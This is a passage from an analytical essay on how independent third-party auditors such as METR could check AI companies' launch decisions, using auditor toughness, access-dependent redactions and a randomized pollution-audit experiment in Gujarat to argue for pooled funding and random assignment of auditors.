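One objection is that outsiders who distrusted the committee must now trust an auditor whom the company chose and perhaps pays. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority over Anthropic that the company can't take away. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that also hosts some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would probably have to step aside. Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors is also generous, since a bank can't ask its supervisor to leave.

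Outside reviewers can depend on companies for access as well as money. METR relies mainly on donations, but its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, describes how needing access affected its work. Until a company approved what METR could disclose about it, that company could have withdrawn without the public being told. METR contested relatively few redactions, and it left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to its assessment. However, the companies had no right to approve the final text, which was an improvement on some of METR's earlier agreements.

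How much a clean report should reassure outsiders depends on how likely the auditor was to report a problem if there was one. Suppose outsiders think there is a 30 percent chance that a committee approved a launch without seeing an important bad result. A tough auditor would find and report this eight times in ten, so a clean report from that auditor lowers the chance to about 8 percent (0.06 out of 0.76). A timid auditor would report it only twice in ten, so a clean report lowers the chance only to about 26 percent (0.24 out of 0.94). Outsiders learn very little from the timid auditor's report, even if everything in it is true.

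Outsiders can't observe an auditor's toughness directly, but they can look at its record of criticism. METR's is fairly good. It has published disagreements with Anthropic's reasoning, and its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that part of a risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. An auditor that had never criticized a client would deserve much less trust. The objection is right that an audit shifts trust to the auditor, but outsiders can examine the auditor's public record, which they can't do with a committee that publishes nothing.

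There is good experimental evidence that how auditors are chosen and paid also affects their honesty. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied pollution audits of factories in Gujarat, India. Each factory normally chose and paid its own auditor, and many auditors reported emissions just below the legal limit whatever the real level. For a random half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other inspectors recheck some readings. Those auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories then cut their pollution.

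AI companies could likewise pay into a common fund and let someone else assign the auditors. Anthropic's criteria exclude evaluators who hold its stock or depend on it financially, yet it and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up evaluation. Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. That doesn't make its evaluators dishonest, but a common fund would make them more independent of the company they assess.

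Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat, because few organizations can evaluate an advanced model and some of them know the companies well. Rechecking would also be harder, since a second inspector can measure a chimney's emissions again but can't easily assess whether a committee exercised good judgment. Rechecking would work best if auditors attested to plain facts, such as whether a committee had received a particular test result before it voted.
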